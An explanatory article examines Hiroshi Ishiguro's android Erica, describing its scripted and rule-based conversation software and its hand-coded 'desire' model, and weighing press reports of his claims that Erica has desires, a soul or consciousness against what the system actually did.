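# Hiroshi Ishiguro's statements about the desires and soul of his android Erica, and how the press reported them

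## Erica, its makers and what it could do

Erica is an android (a robot that looks and moves like a human being) that can hold a spoken conversation. A Japanese research project under the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro unveiled it in Tokyo on 3 August 2015. Ishiguro later told interviewers that he wanted to give androids their own intentions and desires, and a film quoted him as saying that his team believes Erica has a soul. By January 2018, some news reports said he had claimed that Erica was conscious.

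Having desires, being conscious and having a soul are three different things. A programmer can write a motive into a dialogue program, such as keeping a conversation going, and "desire" had roughly that sense in the project's software. Consciousness means having experiences, and a programmed motive doesn't establish whether a machine has any. "Soul" may mean more than consciousness or much less, depending on the speaker. Whether Ishiguro or the press overstated what Erica was depends first on what Erica could do, which changed considerably between 2015 and 2025.

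### Ishiguro and the ERATO project

Ishiguro, born in 1963, hoped to become a painter before he turned to computer science. He has been a professor at Osaka University since 2003. He became known for androids that copy particular people. In the early 2000s he built one in the likeness of his young daughter, and a few years later he built the Geminoid, a double of himself that he has used to give lectures. He treats this work as research into people as much as into machines. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST)'s final evaluation of his project, *ERATO 石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト 事後評価（最終評価）報告書*, one of the principles he set for his younger researchers was that robotics, cognitive science, philosophy and ethics all connect in the larger goal of understanding human beings.

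JST, a state agency, paid for Erica through ERATO, its programme for exploratory basic research. The project ran from July 2014 to March 2020, with an extra year to March 2021, according to JST's *ISHIGURO Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*. The same page describes the robots as "a new test bed for understanding what human is" and lists consciousness and mind among the topics in cognitive science that the work might help explain. This official description presents consciousness as something to learn about by observing people and robots together, and does not include it among the functions to build.

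Three institutions shared the work. Osaka University developed robot bodies and conversations among several robots. Kyoto University, under the speech researcher Tatsuya Kawahara, worked on speech recognition and dialogue. ATR, a research institute near Kyoto where Ishiguro also has a laboratory, combined the parts and tested the result on visitors. Each site had an identical Erica, so there were at least three. About 60 people were on the project in its fifth year. Dylan Glas was the chief architect of the android's system. Nash (2019), in *ERICA*, introduces him as a former senior researcher at Ishiguro's ATR laboratory and guest associate professor at Osaka.

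Press accounts disagree about how much funding Ishiguro's project received. Asian Scientist Magazine's *What Humanoids Can Teach Us About Being Human*, from January 2017, gives a grant of US$16 million. Another reported figure, US$5 million a year for five years, would total US$25 million. *About The Program*, from the funder JST, sets a limit of 1.2 billion yen for each project over about five years, and a JST brochure on ERATO specifies that this means direct costs. At the exchange rate used in the Asian Scientist Magazine article, the limit is about US$10.6 million, which is lower than both other figures. Overheads and the extension year might explain part of the difference from US$16 million, but hardly the difference from US$25 million. The limit applies to the programme in general, and JST may have paid Ishiguro's project a different amount.

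### The android of 2015

Unlike Ishiguro's best-known androids, Erica was not modelled on a living person. JST's announcement of the unveiling, *研究基盤としてのアンドロイド「ＥＲＩＣＡ（エリカ）」を開発* (2015), explains that the team designed its face with computer graphics, made it symmetrical, and used proportions common to faces that people find beautiful. The body would stand 166 centimetres tall and had silicone skin and a wig of human hair. Compressed air drove 19 actuators, mostly in and around the head, so Erica could turn its head, move its lips and change its expression, but could not move its arms or legs. JST planned to raise the number to 30 within about two years so that the arms and the rest of the upper body would move as well.

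Much of the equipment that made Erica work was outside its body. Erica had a camera in each eye and a microphone in each ear, but laser sensors around the room tracked people's positions to within about 10 centimetres, and arrays of microphones identified who was speaking. Ordinary computers nearby ran the software. When a visitor spoke, one program turned the speech into text and another selected a reply. A synthesiser then spoke the reply in a voice that engineers had built from more than 20 hours of recordings of a voice actress. Another program generated the lip and head movements from the sound of the synthesised speech, so the gestures fitted the words closely without the program needing to process their meaning.

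JST's announcement said Erica could introduce itself to visitors to the laboratory, but promised no other subject of conversation. The team prepared more subjects for a public demonstration that August. Synced's *ERICA*, a summary of the 2016 paper on the android's design, describes a screen listing 30 topics, from which visitors took turns asking questions. Erica answered each one and then asked something in return. When a researcher asked whether it was the greatest robot ever, Erica smiled and agreed, then paused, looked worried and added, "That depends on how well my researchers program me."

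A person wrote that line for Erica, though out of context it could pass for self-knowledge. Her conversation at this stage was "all manually crafted as sequences of utterances", as Synced puts it, and the designers left the generation of behaviour from desire and intention for later.

### Autonomous operation and teleoperation

JST called Erica "autonomous", a word that is easily misunderstood. In the glossary to its announcement, JST defines an autonomous conversational android as one that can talk with people without an operator. The definition does not require the robot to choose its own goals.

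People had usually run the laboratory's earlier androids by teleoperation, in which a hidden or distant human controls the robot. With the Geminoid, for example, the operator sits at a computer elsewhere. A camera and motion-capture software record the operator's voice and head and face movements, and the robot reproduces them. A visitor who sensed a mind behind the Geminoid's face was right, because a person was controlling it. When Erica operates autonomously, that impression has to come from the software, the face and the visitor's own expectations.

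Researchers also used Erica in Wizard-of-Oz experiments, which *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) describes as experiments where participants believe that the robot is autonomous while a human operator controls it. These sessions give the programmers a benchmark for the autonomous system. Kyoto's group tried Erica as a listener with many elderly people and compared the autonomous version with the operated one. According to the project's closing report, JST's *石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト*, the two scored about the same on ease of talking and on the impression that Erica was listening. They differed significantly on understanding and empathy, which the group thought still needed work. An anecdote about a moving conversation with Erica is therefore weak evidence of the robot's own abilities unless one knows whether a person was operating it.

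The project also based its final goal on the difference between the two modes. Before the project, Ishiguro's standard was whether an android could pass for human by its looks for 10 to 20 seconds. The new test was whether people talking with the android could tell if a human or a computer was controlling it. The project eventually named this the multimodal Turing test, at the suggestion of JST's evaluators. In their preliminary report, *ERATO石黒共生ヒューマンロボットインタラクションプロジェクト 事後評価（予備評価）報告書*, they judged that Erica had not yet passed. In the final evaluation, JST noted progress, chiefly in the listening experiment, and told the team to keep trying.

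### Longer conversations, 2018 to 2020

By the summer of 2018 Erica could move its arms and waist. A second announcement, Kyoto University's *人間型ロボットによる対話の人間らしさの向上* (2018), lists 44 degrees of freedom across the head, neck, arms and waist. The 2016 paper gave the same total for the first version, but only 19 of those were powered, so the total does not show how many were powered in 2018. The software had also begun to choose speech and gestures based on programmed desires and intentions. Erica's main setting was a waiting room, where it talked with strangers. Kyoto University acknowledged that the content of these conversations was still very limited compared with a human's.

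Two further roles, listener and job interviewer, depended on techniques that keep a person talking. As a listener, Erica nodded and made small sounds of attention at suitable moments. It also picked out a sentence's focus word, the word naming its topic, and asked about it. In the announcement's example, a person says that games are good for a change of mood. The focus word is "games", and a question about games will usually suit. This method requires little comprehension, and a person with something to tell may not notice how little the program understands.

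The evaluators from JST praised Erica for holding five-minute conversations that almost never broke down, in the roles of listener, interviewer and new acquaintance. They also noted that people had written the demonstration scenarios by hand, and that the interviewer's follow-up questions were monotonous, with one stock request to explain whatever the candidate had just mentioned. At ATR the team kept an Erica running in a lobby booth for more than a year, and quite a few of those who talked with it thought a person was operating it, according to JST. By 2020 Ishiguro himself said Erica could talk with a stranger for about 10 minutes, on some 150 topics, which was a real advance on self-introductions but still far from open conversation.

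The project also sought publicity, and got it. JST counted 207 items in newspapers, in magazines, on television and on the web, and its evaluators thought outreach the most praiseworthy thing about the whole undertaking. A few dates matter for the statements about desires, soul and consciousness:

- **3 August 2015:** the project presents Erica at Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo.
- **March 2016:** the project shows three conversational systems at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Ishiguro gives a keynote talk, an event that JST's *About Project* lists among its news.
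- **2017:** the Guardian publishes a short film about Erica, with the remark about a soul.
- **January 2018:** news outlets report that Erica is to become a television newsreader. The broadcaster Nippon TV did later present it as an announcer.
- **31 July 2018:** the project announces the improved Erica together with ibuki, a childlike android on wheels.

### Erica since 2020

Kyoto University kept using Erica after the project closed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it lent the android to a study of companionship for people in quarantine. Ishii, Winata and colleagues (2021), in *ERICA*, simulated quarantine and compared Erica on a video call with Nora, an animated character on a web page. Participants found Erica more empathetic and more engaged in the conversation. The researchers attributed this to the android's facial expressions and gestures.

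In 2024 Erica interviewed researchers at SIGDIAL, an academic conference on dialogue systems. *Human-Like Embodied AI Interviewer* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the interviews, which lasted two or three minutes and were about conversational AI. The 42 participants were split between Erica and Teleco, a simpler robot with a screen for a face. The researchers could have let a language model write follow-up questions, but they used fixed ones so that the answers would be comparable. If an answer was very short, or contained no word such as "because", the robot asked for more. If a participant agreed that AI should be human-like, the robot next asked about negative human traits; if the participant disagreed, it went straight to a question about misuse.

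Of the 42 participants, 29 (69 per cent) described the experience as positive. This result deserves some caution because there was no formal questionnaire. The robot itself asked people how they had felt about the interview, and many people will be polite to an interviewer's face. The figure also combines responses to the two robots. In conversation afterwards, some participants told Pang and colleagues that Erica's human likeness unsettled them, while others valued the sense of being in someone's company.

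Erica's largest recent public appearance was at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, where it had 513 conversations over six days in August. Two visitors at a time sat facing Erica, and each talked for about a minute on a light subject while it listened. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) explain that a trained model timed Erica's nods and murmurs, while GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, composed its short replies ("What kind of ramen did you eat?"). GPT-4.1 then picked out the main points of the two talks and wrote a question to start a discussion between the visitors. Erica's lines in 2015 were hand-written, and this version of Erica did not exist when Ishiguro made the remarks that newspapers reported. The microphones and speech recognition usually worked despite the loud, echoing pavilion. The team collected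 no data from visitors, for privacy reasons, so their opinions of Erica are unknown. Lala and colleagues also concede that the conversation was not truly three-way, because Erica could attend to only one speaker at a time during the listening phase.

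## "Intentions and desires": what Ishiguro said and what was programmed

### The interviews, 2015 to 2020

Ishiguro's early remarks about desire concerned robots that did not exist yet. In the Guardian's *Erica, the 'most beautiful and intelligent' android, leads Japan's robot revolution* (31 December 2015), he said that to converse freely, robots would have to guess a person's intentions and desires, then consult "an internal system" so that their response partly or wholly matched them. He was describing a goal, and the desires he meant were the human's. The newspaper went further in its opening, where it said that Erica "enjoys the theatre and animated films" and would like to visit south-east Asia. These tastes, like the rest of Erica's lines at the time, almost certainly came from a scriptwriter. In July 2017 the technology site Singularity Hub reported that giving androids desires was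 still a work in progress.

The clearest claim about Erica itself dates from February 2018, when Ishiguro was in Vienna for a conference on robots and philosophy. In his keynote abstract, *Studies on Interactive Robots* (2018), he said he would discuss "intention/desire, experiences, emotion and consciousness". Two journalists interviewed him together for an hour and wrote rather different articles.

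Verrycken (2018), writing in the Belgian newspaper De Tijd on 24 February, described intentions and desires as the next step for Ishiguro's robots, but added that, according to Ishiguro, Erica already showed signs of them. The article then quotes him in Dutch: "She wants to have conversations and wants to be liked." Traxler's *Auch Menschen sind nur komplexe Maschinen* (2018), published that spring in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, quotes him in German on the same subject: "we are trying to install it in robots". He told the two journalists that a robot with desires or intentions could hold much more authentic conversations, and he named desire, along with consciousness, as the challenge for the next decade. Traxler's article does not include the sentence about Erica wanting to be liked.

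The two accounts are compatible if Ishiguro meant that Erica had a first, crude version of something that would take ten years to finish. The word "already" is Verrycken's and appears outside the quotation marks. Still, a Belgian reader could conclude that Erica wanted to be liked, while an Austrian reader could conclude that nobody had yet built a robot that wanted anything.

A year later Ishiguro described the work much more plainly, in an interview in the catalogue of a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican in London. Google Arts & Culture's *Hiroshi Ishiguro* reproduces the interview. He said the team was now concentrating on autonomous androids with intentions and desires, and that "it is just a complicated computer program". He was contrasting the program with software that learns, so he was not quite admitting that the desires were unreal. But he went on to describe the current work as simulation,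 saying the program had to "simulate the intentions and desires of a human". Later in the interview he called installing intentions and desires in a robot "my goal".

Ishiguro also made the claim to a technical audience. His Japanese slides for a 2019 talk introduce an android with a desire for approval and to build relationships, and the next slide shows Erica. In a summary of his next large grant, *Studies on intelligent systems for dialogue toward the human-machine symbiotic society* (2020), he again made a forecast, writing that before long home appliances as well as robots "will have intentions and desires". The published description of Bloomberg's 2022 film about Japanese android makers, Vance's *Meet the Robots Powering Japan's New Tech Movement*, does not name or quote Ishiguro.

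### What Erica ran at the time

The project planned from the beginning to model desire. JST's project page lists communication based on "a hierarchical model consisting of desire, intention, and behavior" among the technologies to develop, but the early programs did not contain such a model.

*Talking with ERICA, an autonomous android* (Inoue, Milhorat and colleagues, September 2016) describes a version of Erica that played two roles, laboratory guide and counsellor, and could chat about 31 personal topics. When a visitor asked a question, the program looked for the closest match in its database and gave the stored answer. If a pause followed, it asked a related question. For instance, when asked about its hobbies, Erica named films, sports and cartoons, waited, and then asked whether the visitor liked the same things. The pause triggered this question, although it looks like curiosity about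 the visitor.

The 2017 version took the initiative more often. Milhorat, Lala and colleagues, in *A conversational dialogue manager for the humanoid robot ERICA*, gave it a "proactive initiator", a set of rules that responded to silence and movement. After two seconds of silence in a question-and-answer exchange, Erica asked a follow-up question. After five seconds, it chose a new topic at random, favouring topics close to the current one. When somebody came within 2.5 metres, it said hello and could offer to talk. Anyone who met this Erica might well have said that it wanted to talk, but neither paper describes a desire component, and the rules did not require one.

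Both papers come from Kyoto University, while the group at ATR was developing the desire system. The project's announcement of 31 July 2018 is the earliest dated evidence that this system was running. Papers about it followed in 2019, including Ishiguro, Minato and Koyama's *Development of an Autonomous Android with Conversational Capability*. So Erica had no programmed desires when the Guardian visited in 2015. ATR may have had a prototype by February 2018, five months before the announcement, and Ishiguro may have had it in mind when he spoke in Vienna that month.

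### How the desire system worked

The full account came out in 2022, after the project had closed. *A study of interactive robot architecture*, by Minato, Sakai and colleagues, including Ishiguro, explains that a voice assistant gets its purpose from the user's request. A robot chatting with a stranger in a lounge has no such purpose, so it needs some other basis for deciding whether to speak and what to speak about. For this, the researchers gave the robot the desires that people show in conversation.

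Erica's developers took a list of seven desires from Haruki (2013), a Japanese study of everyday talk at home: to gain knowledge, to empathise, to seek what is pleasant, to avoid discomfort, to win approval, to engage in communication and to keep communication going. To suit a first meeting between strangers, they also drew on other research, particularly politeness theory, which holds that people want others to approve of them and want to act unimpeded. They settled on two groups of desires instead of building seven separate components. Personal desires concern the relationship Erica is to have with the visitor, and social desires concern being accepted and giving the visitor a fair share of the conversation. In his slides, Ishiguro attributes the android's humanlike behaviour to competition between the two groups.

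Some of Haruki's seven desires are easy to recognise in the finished program. Approval is the clearest, because Erica keeps a running estimate of how much the visitor likes the android. Empathy becomes a score for how well the two parties' interests match. The desire to keep communication going corresponds to rules for starting a new topic after a silence and for recovering from misunderstandings. Knowledge is a weaker case because, although Erica asks questions and stores the answers, such as a name or a favourite food, people wrote the questions in advance. Pleasure is a number that affects Erica's face, but no stated rule makes the program choose topics to raise it.

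In the project's hierarchy, a desire leads to an intention, and an intention leads to speech or movement. For example, the desire to build a relationship leads to the intention to pick a topic that suits the present degree of intimacy, and this starts a particular script. Minato and colleagues explain that "there was no explicit variable called desire" and that they had hard-coded it as a rule governing the other quantities. ATR's 2020 poster about the android had listed desire among its internal states, alongside intention and emotion.

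The quantities that do change are these:

- **Favourability:** how much Erica "likes" the visitor, from −1 to 1, and a separate estimate of how much the visitor likes Erica.
- **Self-disclosure:** how private the conversation may become, from 0 to 1, with one value for Erica and one for the visitor. The average of the two is the strength of the relationship.
- **Priority:** whose wishes count when the topic changes, from −1 (the visitor's) to 1 (Erica's).
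- **Mood and emotion:** pleasure, arousal and dominance, each from −1 to 1. Mood shifts gradually and emotion can change with a single reply.

Simple observations update the estimate of how much the visitor likes Erica:

| What the visitor does | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Pays a compliment | +0.05 |
| Asks a question | +0.02 |
| Talks more than Erica over 50 seconds | +0.02 |
| Spends most of 50 seconds looking at Erica | +0.02 |
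| Spends more of 50 seconds looking right away than at Erica | −0.02 |
| Ignores a question from Erica | −0.05 |
| Uses a contemptuous phrase | −0.2 |

People wrote 80 scripts on 25 topics for Erica's conversations. Each script is a decision tree with a line for Erica, the replies a visitor might give, and her next line for each reply. The topics lie on a circular map. Distance from the centre represents how private a topic is, and the angle between two topics represents how much their content differs.

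### One visitor's turn

Suppose Erica has just asked a visitor what kind of books she likes. The visitor smiles and says, "Romance, mostly Jane Austen. You have a lovely voice."

The speech recogniser turns the visitor's words into text, and the script follows its branch for "romance" to Erica's next line. The programmers have given Erica a preference for romance, so the answer also raises Erica's favourability towards the visitor. The compliment adds 0.05 to the estimate of how much the visitor likes Erica. A camera classifies the visitor's expression every 50 milliseconds. If she looks happy for most of the time she is speaking, the program records her interest in the topic as favourable.

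When the script ends, the program compares the visitor's interest with Erica's, which the programmers also set by hand. Both are favourable, so the empathy score is 1, the maximum, and Erica's favourability and pleasure each rise by 0.1. Erica's self-disclosure rises with its favourability, which makes more private topics available. The program estimates the visitor's self-disclosure by multiplying the privacy level of the topic by a factor that grows as her words become more specific, so "Jane Austen" should count for more than "romance" alone.

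Erica then waits for T − C × P, where T is how long the visitor took to start speaking in the last silence, C is a constant and P is the priority value. If the visitor took four seconds last time and C × P is one, Erica waits three seconds. If the visitor asks something first, the program looks for a script that answers it. If she stays silent, the program chooses a topic. The priority value determines whether the topic should suit Erica's level of self-disclosure or the visitor's. Since the visitor seemed interested in books, the program picks the available topic closest in content. If she had seemed bored, it would have picked a moderately different one to try to find something she preferred.

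Erica behaves differently with a less willing visitor. When one person in the trials gave short answers and took out his smartphone, Erica stopped introducing topics and the two sat in silence. A timer that introduced a topic every five seconds would have carried on, so the stored quantities do affect how Erica behaves.

Some of the rules are harder to make sense of. If Erica and the visitor both dislike a topic, the empathy score is −1, the minimum, on the grounds that such a topic is unpleasant to discuss. Yet Erica's favourability towards the visitor then rises by 0.1, the same as when both enjoy the topic. Perhaps shared dislikes are supposed to bring people together, but Minato and colleagues don't explain the difference.

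A more important gap concerns the desire to be liked. According to the paper, Erica adjusts the balance of initiative to make the visitor like it more. But the numerical rules given for that balance depend on who chose the previous topics. One rule favours whoever chose more of the last eight topics, and another favours whoever has chosen fewer over the whole conversation. The program does estimate how much the visitor likes Erica, but neither rule uses that estimate, so the published rules don't show how a low score would lead Erica to do more to be liked.

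The team also did not test whether the desires improved the conversation. It did not run a version of Erica that had the same scripts but lacked the desire rules. After observing the trials, Minato and colleagues write only that control by desire and intention "might produce natural interactions", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### The belief-desire-intention model

Programs with desires already existed. The standard design is the belief-desire-intention model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of how people reason about what to do. The program stores beliefs about its situation and desires, which are goals it might pursue. It selects a goal, takes a suitable plan from a library, and forms an intention, which is a commitment to carry out the plan. A robot that stored the belief that a visitor was thirsty and the goal of helping visitors could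 select a plan for fetching water and carry it out.

Minato and colleagues considered the model unsuitable for small talk because it is good at working out how to reach a definite goal, which a chat seldom has. They cite a support agent for victims of cyberbullying, which could reason about what help to offer but would not start an ordinary conversation. An agent from 1998, not strictly of this type, came closer to Erica. It had wishes about the user's tastes, such as wanting the user to like music, but could satisfy such a wish in a single exchange. The team wanted something that would influence the whole conversation, while scripts based on people's small-talk habits could supply the individual lines.

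This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it makes Erica's desires less explicit than those of many earlier programs. A belief-desire-intention agent stores each goal as an entry that it can compare with others or drop. Erica's program can't inspect its desire for approval or drop it, because the desire exists only in the rules that the programmers wrote. The same is true of its tastes. Minato and colleagues acknowledge that Erica's preferences don't come from its own experience, and that people who talk with it may therefore find them unreal.

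### Does this count as desire?

That depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagreed about long before Erica was built. On a functional view, a desire is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour. In a well-known version from 1987, Michael Smith argued that to desire something is to be in a state that disposes you to bring it about, and that tends to persist when you notice it hasn't happened yet. The best argument for this view is that people have many desires they aren't feeling. A mother who is fast asleep still wants her children to do well, which would be impossible if a desire had to be a feeling.

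Erica meets a weak version of this standard, at least for keeping a conversation going. Silence prompts it to act, it can respond in more than one way, and it stops when the visitor says goodbye. But a thermostat would meet an even weaker version, and many functionalists require more than that. In Smith's account, a desire combines with a belief about how to satisfy it to produce action. Erica has little that could serve as such a belief. Minato and colleagues list among the system's shortcomings that it does not predict the effects of its behaviour and compare them with what happens. It starts a topic because a rule selects one, and does not estimate whether the topic will please the visitor more than silence would.

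Other philosophers hold that when people want something, it seems good or attractive to them, or they at least tend to feel pleased on getting it. This view also accounts for the sleeping mother, who would be delighted to hear that her children were thriving. Warren Quinn supported a view of this kind in 1993 with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in the radios being on. Quinn thought that this disposition gave the man no reason to act, and many readers have concluded that it isn't really a desire either. In 1994, Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot act at all but hope for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains. If they have desires, then desire doesn't require a disposition to act, and feeling may be what matters.

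By this standard Erica resembles the man with the radios. The nearest thing in the program to enjoyment is the pleasure value, a number that rises when a visitor smiles and helps to set the expression on Erica's face. Calling the number "pleasure" doesn't give Erica any feeling, and Minato and colleagues do not claim that it does. The scripts and update rules account for what Erica says and does without any felt desire, so its friendly behaviour is not evidence of one. The design makes "wants to have conversations" defensible in a thin functional sense, though it doesn't settle which definition of desire is correct. "Wants to be liked" is harder to defend even in that sense, because the approval score isn't linked to the choice of what to do.

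Ishiguro often used "desire" in a very thin sense. On a 2019 slide, he equated a system's becoming autonomous with its having intentions and desires, which explains how he could expect home appliances to have them. But he did not think this settled the matter. During the Vienna interview, after talking about installing desire, he broke off, opened his laptop and began typing. When the journalists asked what he was writing, he said, according to Traxler, that the problem was to work out how desire, experience and feeling are related.

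## "Erica has a soul": what Ishiguro meant and what people believed

### The film and its speakers

The remark about a soul became known through *Erica: Man Made*, a 15-minute documentary that the Guardian released in April 2017. According to The Next Web's *The story of Erica, the most autonomous humanoid robot on earth* (2017), Ishiguro and Dylan Glas, the android's chief architect, discuss whether Erica has a soul, among other questions. Erica also speaks in the film.

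Verrycken's article in De Tijd opens with Erica's lines from a short documentary, probably this one. Erica says that people address it as a person, unlike a dog or a toaster, and that humans have a deep need to feel special in the universe. It also says it hopes to leave its room one day. The team almost certainly wrote these lines, since Erica's programs at the time chose among stored sentences. The line about leaving the room resembles the engineers' plans to give Erica more movement.

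Documentary Storm, a website that summarises documentaries, paraphrases the passage on the soul as saying that most people in Japan believe everything has a soul, so Ishiguro and his team are convinced that Erica has one. The English sentence attributed to Ishiguro, "So therefore, we believe Erica has a soul", is unconfirmed. But he made the same argument to Verrycken in Vienna, and De Tijd quoted him directly, in Dutch, on 24 February 2018: "We believe that everything has a soul. Erica too."

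### What the argument establishes

Written out in full, the argument is short:

1. Everything has a soul.
2. Erica is one of the things that exist.
3. Therefore, Erica has a soul.

The conclusion follows, but the argument does not depend on Erica's speech recognition, human face, programmed desires or any other feature. It applies equally to the chair Erica sits on, the toaster in Erica's speech, and Erica with the power off, so having a soul in this sense does not distinguish Erica from other objects.

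Documentary Storm's version is an even weaker argument, because it starts from what most Japanese people believe. A common belief can explain why a team in Japan would say that Erica has a soul, but it isn't a reason to think it's true.

Ishiguro seems to have been explaining an attitude. He was telling Verrycken why Japan accepts robots so readily, and he gave Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, as one reason. Just before mentioning souls, he said that the Japanese do not think a body of flesh is necessary for humanity. This claim is more specific than animism, which does not involve accepting objects as human, but it is still about whom people are willing to accept, not what happens inside a robot.

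In the same interview, Verrycken asked Ishiguro about adding consciousness to robots. Ishiguro answered "Why not?", but he said that people can feel consciousness without being able to explain it, and he agreed that nobody yet knew how to build it. Since he also said that Erica already had a soul, he did not mean consciousness by "soul", unless he was contradicting himself.

### Soul, heart and mind in Japanese

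Translation makes the remark harder to interpret. "Soul" usually corresponds to *tamashii* (魂), the spirit of a person, which in many traditions outlasts the body. Speakers also use the word for the spirit someone puts into a task, without implying that the object they work on has feelings. A well-known baseball motto, *ikkyū nyūkon*, means putting one's soul into every pitch.

The word *kokoro* (心) covers thought, feeling and will, and is commonly translated as either "heart" or "mind". The philosopher Masayoshi Shibata used it in the title of a 2002 public lecture in Kanazawa on whether robots can have a mind, and he explained the phenomena of *kokoro* as thoughts, emotions and sensations. By 2019 Toru Nishigaki, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo who writes on information and media, described the question of whether a *kokoro* dwells in machines as commonplace. Japanese has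 a separate word, *ishiki* (意識), for consciousness in the technical sense.

Saying that Erica has a *kokoro* would therefore be much bolder than saying it has a *tamashii* in the sense that everything has one. It is unclear from the English and Dutch reports which word Ishiguro meant, though "everything has a soul" fits *tamashii* better.

Erica once said *kokoro* ("heart") by accident. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Attentive Listening System with Android ERICA* that, when listening, Erica sometimes repeats the focus word, which the program takes to be the latest noun or adjective. When a participant said that a trip still remained in their heart, Erica replied, "Heart." The evaluators marked the reply as inappropriate because "heart" was part of an idiom, not the topic.

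### An object that might deserve rights

In 2020, an interviewer for Goethe-Institut's *Reality is catching up to science fiction* asked Ishiguro whether Erica has "a heart, or perhaps, better said, a soul". Ishiguro replied, "I actually think of ERICA as an object. Maybe I'm different." He suggested that he was used to androids because he had one of himself, and that the researchers who worked on Erica every day at ATR would look at it as though they were raising a child.

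Strictly, this does not contradict what he said in Vienna. If everything has a soul, Erica can be an object and still have one. But the interviewer gave him the chance to say that Erica had a soul, and he declined. "Maybe I'm different" also suggests that he expected other people to say yes. The "we" who believe in Erica's soul may have been the Japanese in general, or his team, more than Ishiguro himself.

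Later in the Goethe-Institut interview, he said that robots deserve rights. He reasoned that societies gave rights to freed slaves and then to animals, so robots that can interact with people should have them too. But because robots can interact with people only in certain situations, he said, any rights for Erica would depend on its working conditions, which at the time meant a planned science fiction film. Erica already had a representative in the United States and a contract with a production company.

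Interaction is an unusual basis for rights. Most arguments for animal rights are based on an animal's capacity to suffer, whether or not it interacts with anybody. Enslaved people were entitled to freedom before any society admitted it, so neither comparison shows that interaction is enough. The argument is still consistent with calling Erica an object, because it doesn't require Erica to have an inner life. A society could also protect robots for the sake of people attached to them, much as it protects monuments.

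### Humanity as something people sense

Ishiguro's wider view helps reconcile these answers. In *Humanoid and Android Science* (2006), he and the roboticist Minoru Asada argue that people always attribute human qualities to whatever they communicate with. They also distinguish conscious from unconscious recognition. A visitor may know that an android is a machine and still react to it as a person, because its face and voice activate the brain's models of human faces and voices. They say android research should find out which features cause this reaction.

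Fifteen years later he returned to the same idea, this time treating being human as partly a status that other people give. *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots* (Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro, 2022) records a written interview from late 2021 in which Ishiguro says there is no scientific definition of a human being. He expects people to accept future robots as human once the robots become more expressive and autonomous, and then to grant them rights, at least a right to careful treatment.

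Ishiguro put his view most simply in *How Human Is Human?*, an interview Nautilus published on 2 March 2026. He said the Japanese can sense humanity in natural things and in places such as shrines. His method is to "develop the robot and see if you can feel the humanity there". He also called the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text, "meaningless", partly because it leaves out gesture and eye contact and partly because nobody has defined what a human is. The second reason is weak, because Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 so that people could compare machines with humans without first agreeing on a definition of thinking.

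Ishiguro told Nautilus that making a robot a little less human encourages people to imagine more. In a Barbican interview that Google Arts & Culture reproduces, he describes a robot built on that idea, the Telenoid, which has no definite age or sex, so people fill in its identity for themselves.

Books on Asia's *Review—How Human is Human?*, a review of Ishiguro's book of that name, calls him a materialist who doubts that people have the kind of soul or free will they think they have. If that reading is right, he attributes very little to Erica when he says it has a soul, because he doesn't think humans have much more.

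One objection is that people can sense humanity where there is none. Ishiguro could answer that humanity simply is what people sense, but then a shrine has it too, and knowing that a robot has it no longer helps anyone tell whether the robot thinks or feels. If he means instead that the feeling is a sign of something inside the robot, much of his experience is weak evidence. Asian Review of Books' *How Human Is Human?* points out that the androids in his book all have human operators, so the humanity that people sensed may have been the operator's.

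### Does animism explain the reaction to Erica?

Ishiguro's soul argument rests on a claim about Japan, which he explains with what he calls the "Island Hypothesis". He told Jiang and colleagues that Japan's long isolation produced a family-like society and an animistic way of thinking that does not separate humans from other things. Europeans, by contrast, were surrounded by rivals and had to learn to tell humans, enemies and objects apart, he told the Goethe-Institut.

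These are conjectures. The first is weakened by the animist traditions that anthropologists have described among mainland peoples in Siberia and the Amazon, which show that island life is not necessary for animism. Livshits notes in a thesis on Japanese androids that scholars widely cite culture and religion as influences on Japan's robotics. This shows that the explanation is popular, but not how much religion affects people's responses to robots.

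The premise that everything has a soul is also only a rough summary of Shinto, whose *kami*, or spirits, are associated with particular places, ancestors and natural things. The eighteenth-century scholar Motoori Norinaga described *kami* as whatever is out of the ordinary and inspires awe, which would include some trees but not most. People do perform rituals for everyday objects. At *hari-kuyō*, a festival for broken needles, they thank the needles and lay them to rest in soft tofu. But they can take part without believing that needles have experiences.

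One survey gives little support to the idea that animism made the Japanese unusually fond of robots. For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes towards robots. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the sample came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the results do not represent whole countries.

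In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese university and an American one. The Japanese staff had far more experience with robots, yet in tests of automatic associations, both groups linked pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots. Neither study measured beliefs about souls, so neither tests the premise, but both count against Ishiguro's inference from it that the Japanese accept robots more readily.

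His own observations also count against it. When the Goethe-Institut asked whether people outside Japan react differently to Erica, he said their reaction is the same but "what they say is different". That fits his 2006 theory that the reaction comes from human brains in general. Mark Coeckelbergh, the Belgian philosopher who invited him to Vienna, similarly told Verrycken that people first approach a robot as something alive because they are social creatures. If so, animism may give Japanese speakers a natural way to describe the reaction, while a German who feels it might say only that the robot is uncanny or impressive.

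### Did visitors think a human was there?

Ishiguro told the Goethe-Institut that in the project's multimodal Turing test, three of 11 people said they were absolutely certain they had spoken to a real person. That is 27 per cent, but with so few participants the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 61 per cent.

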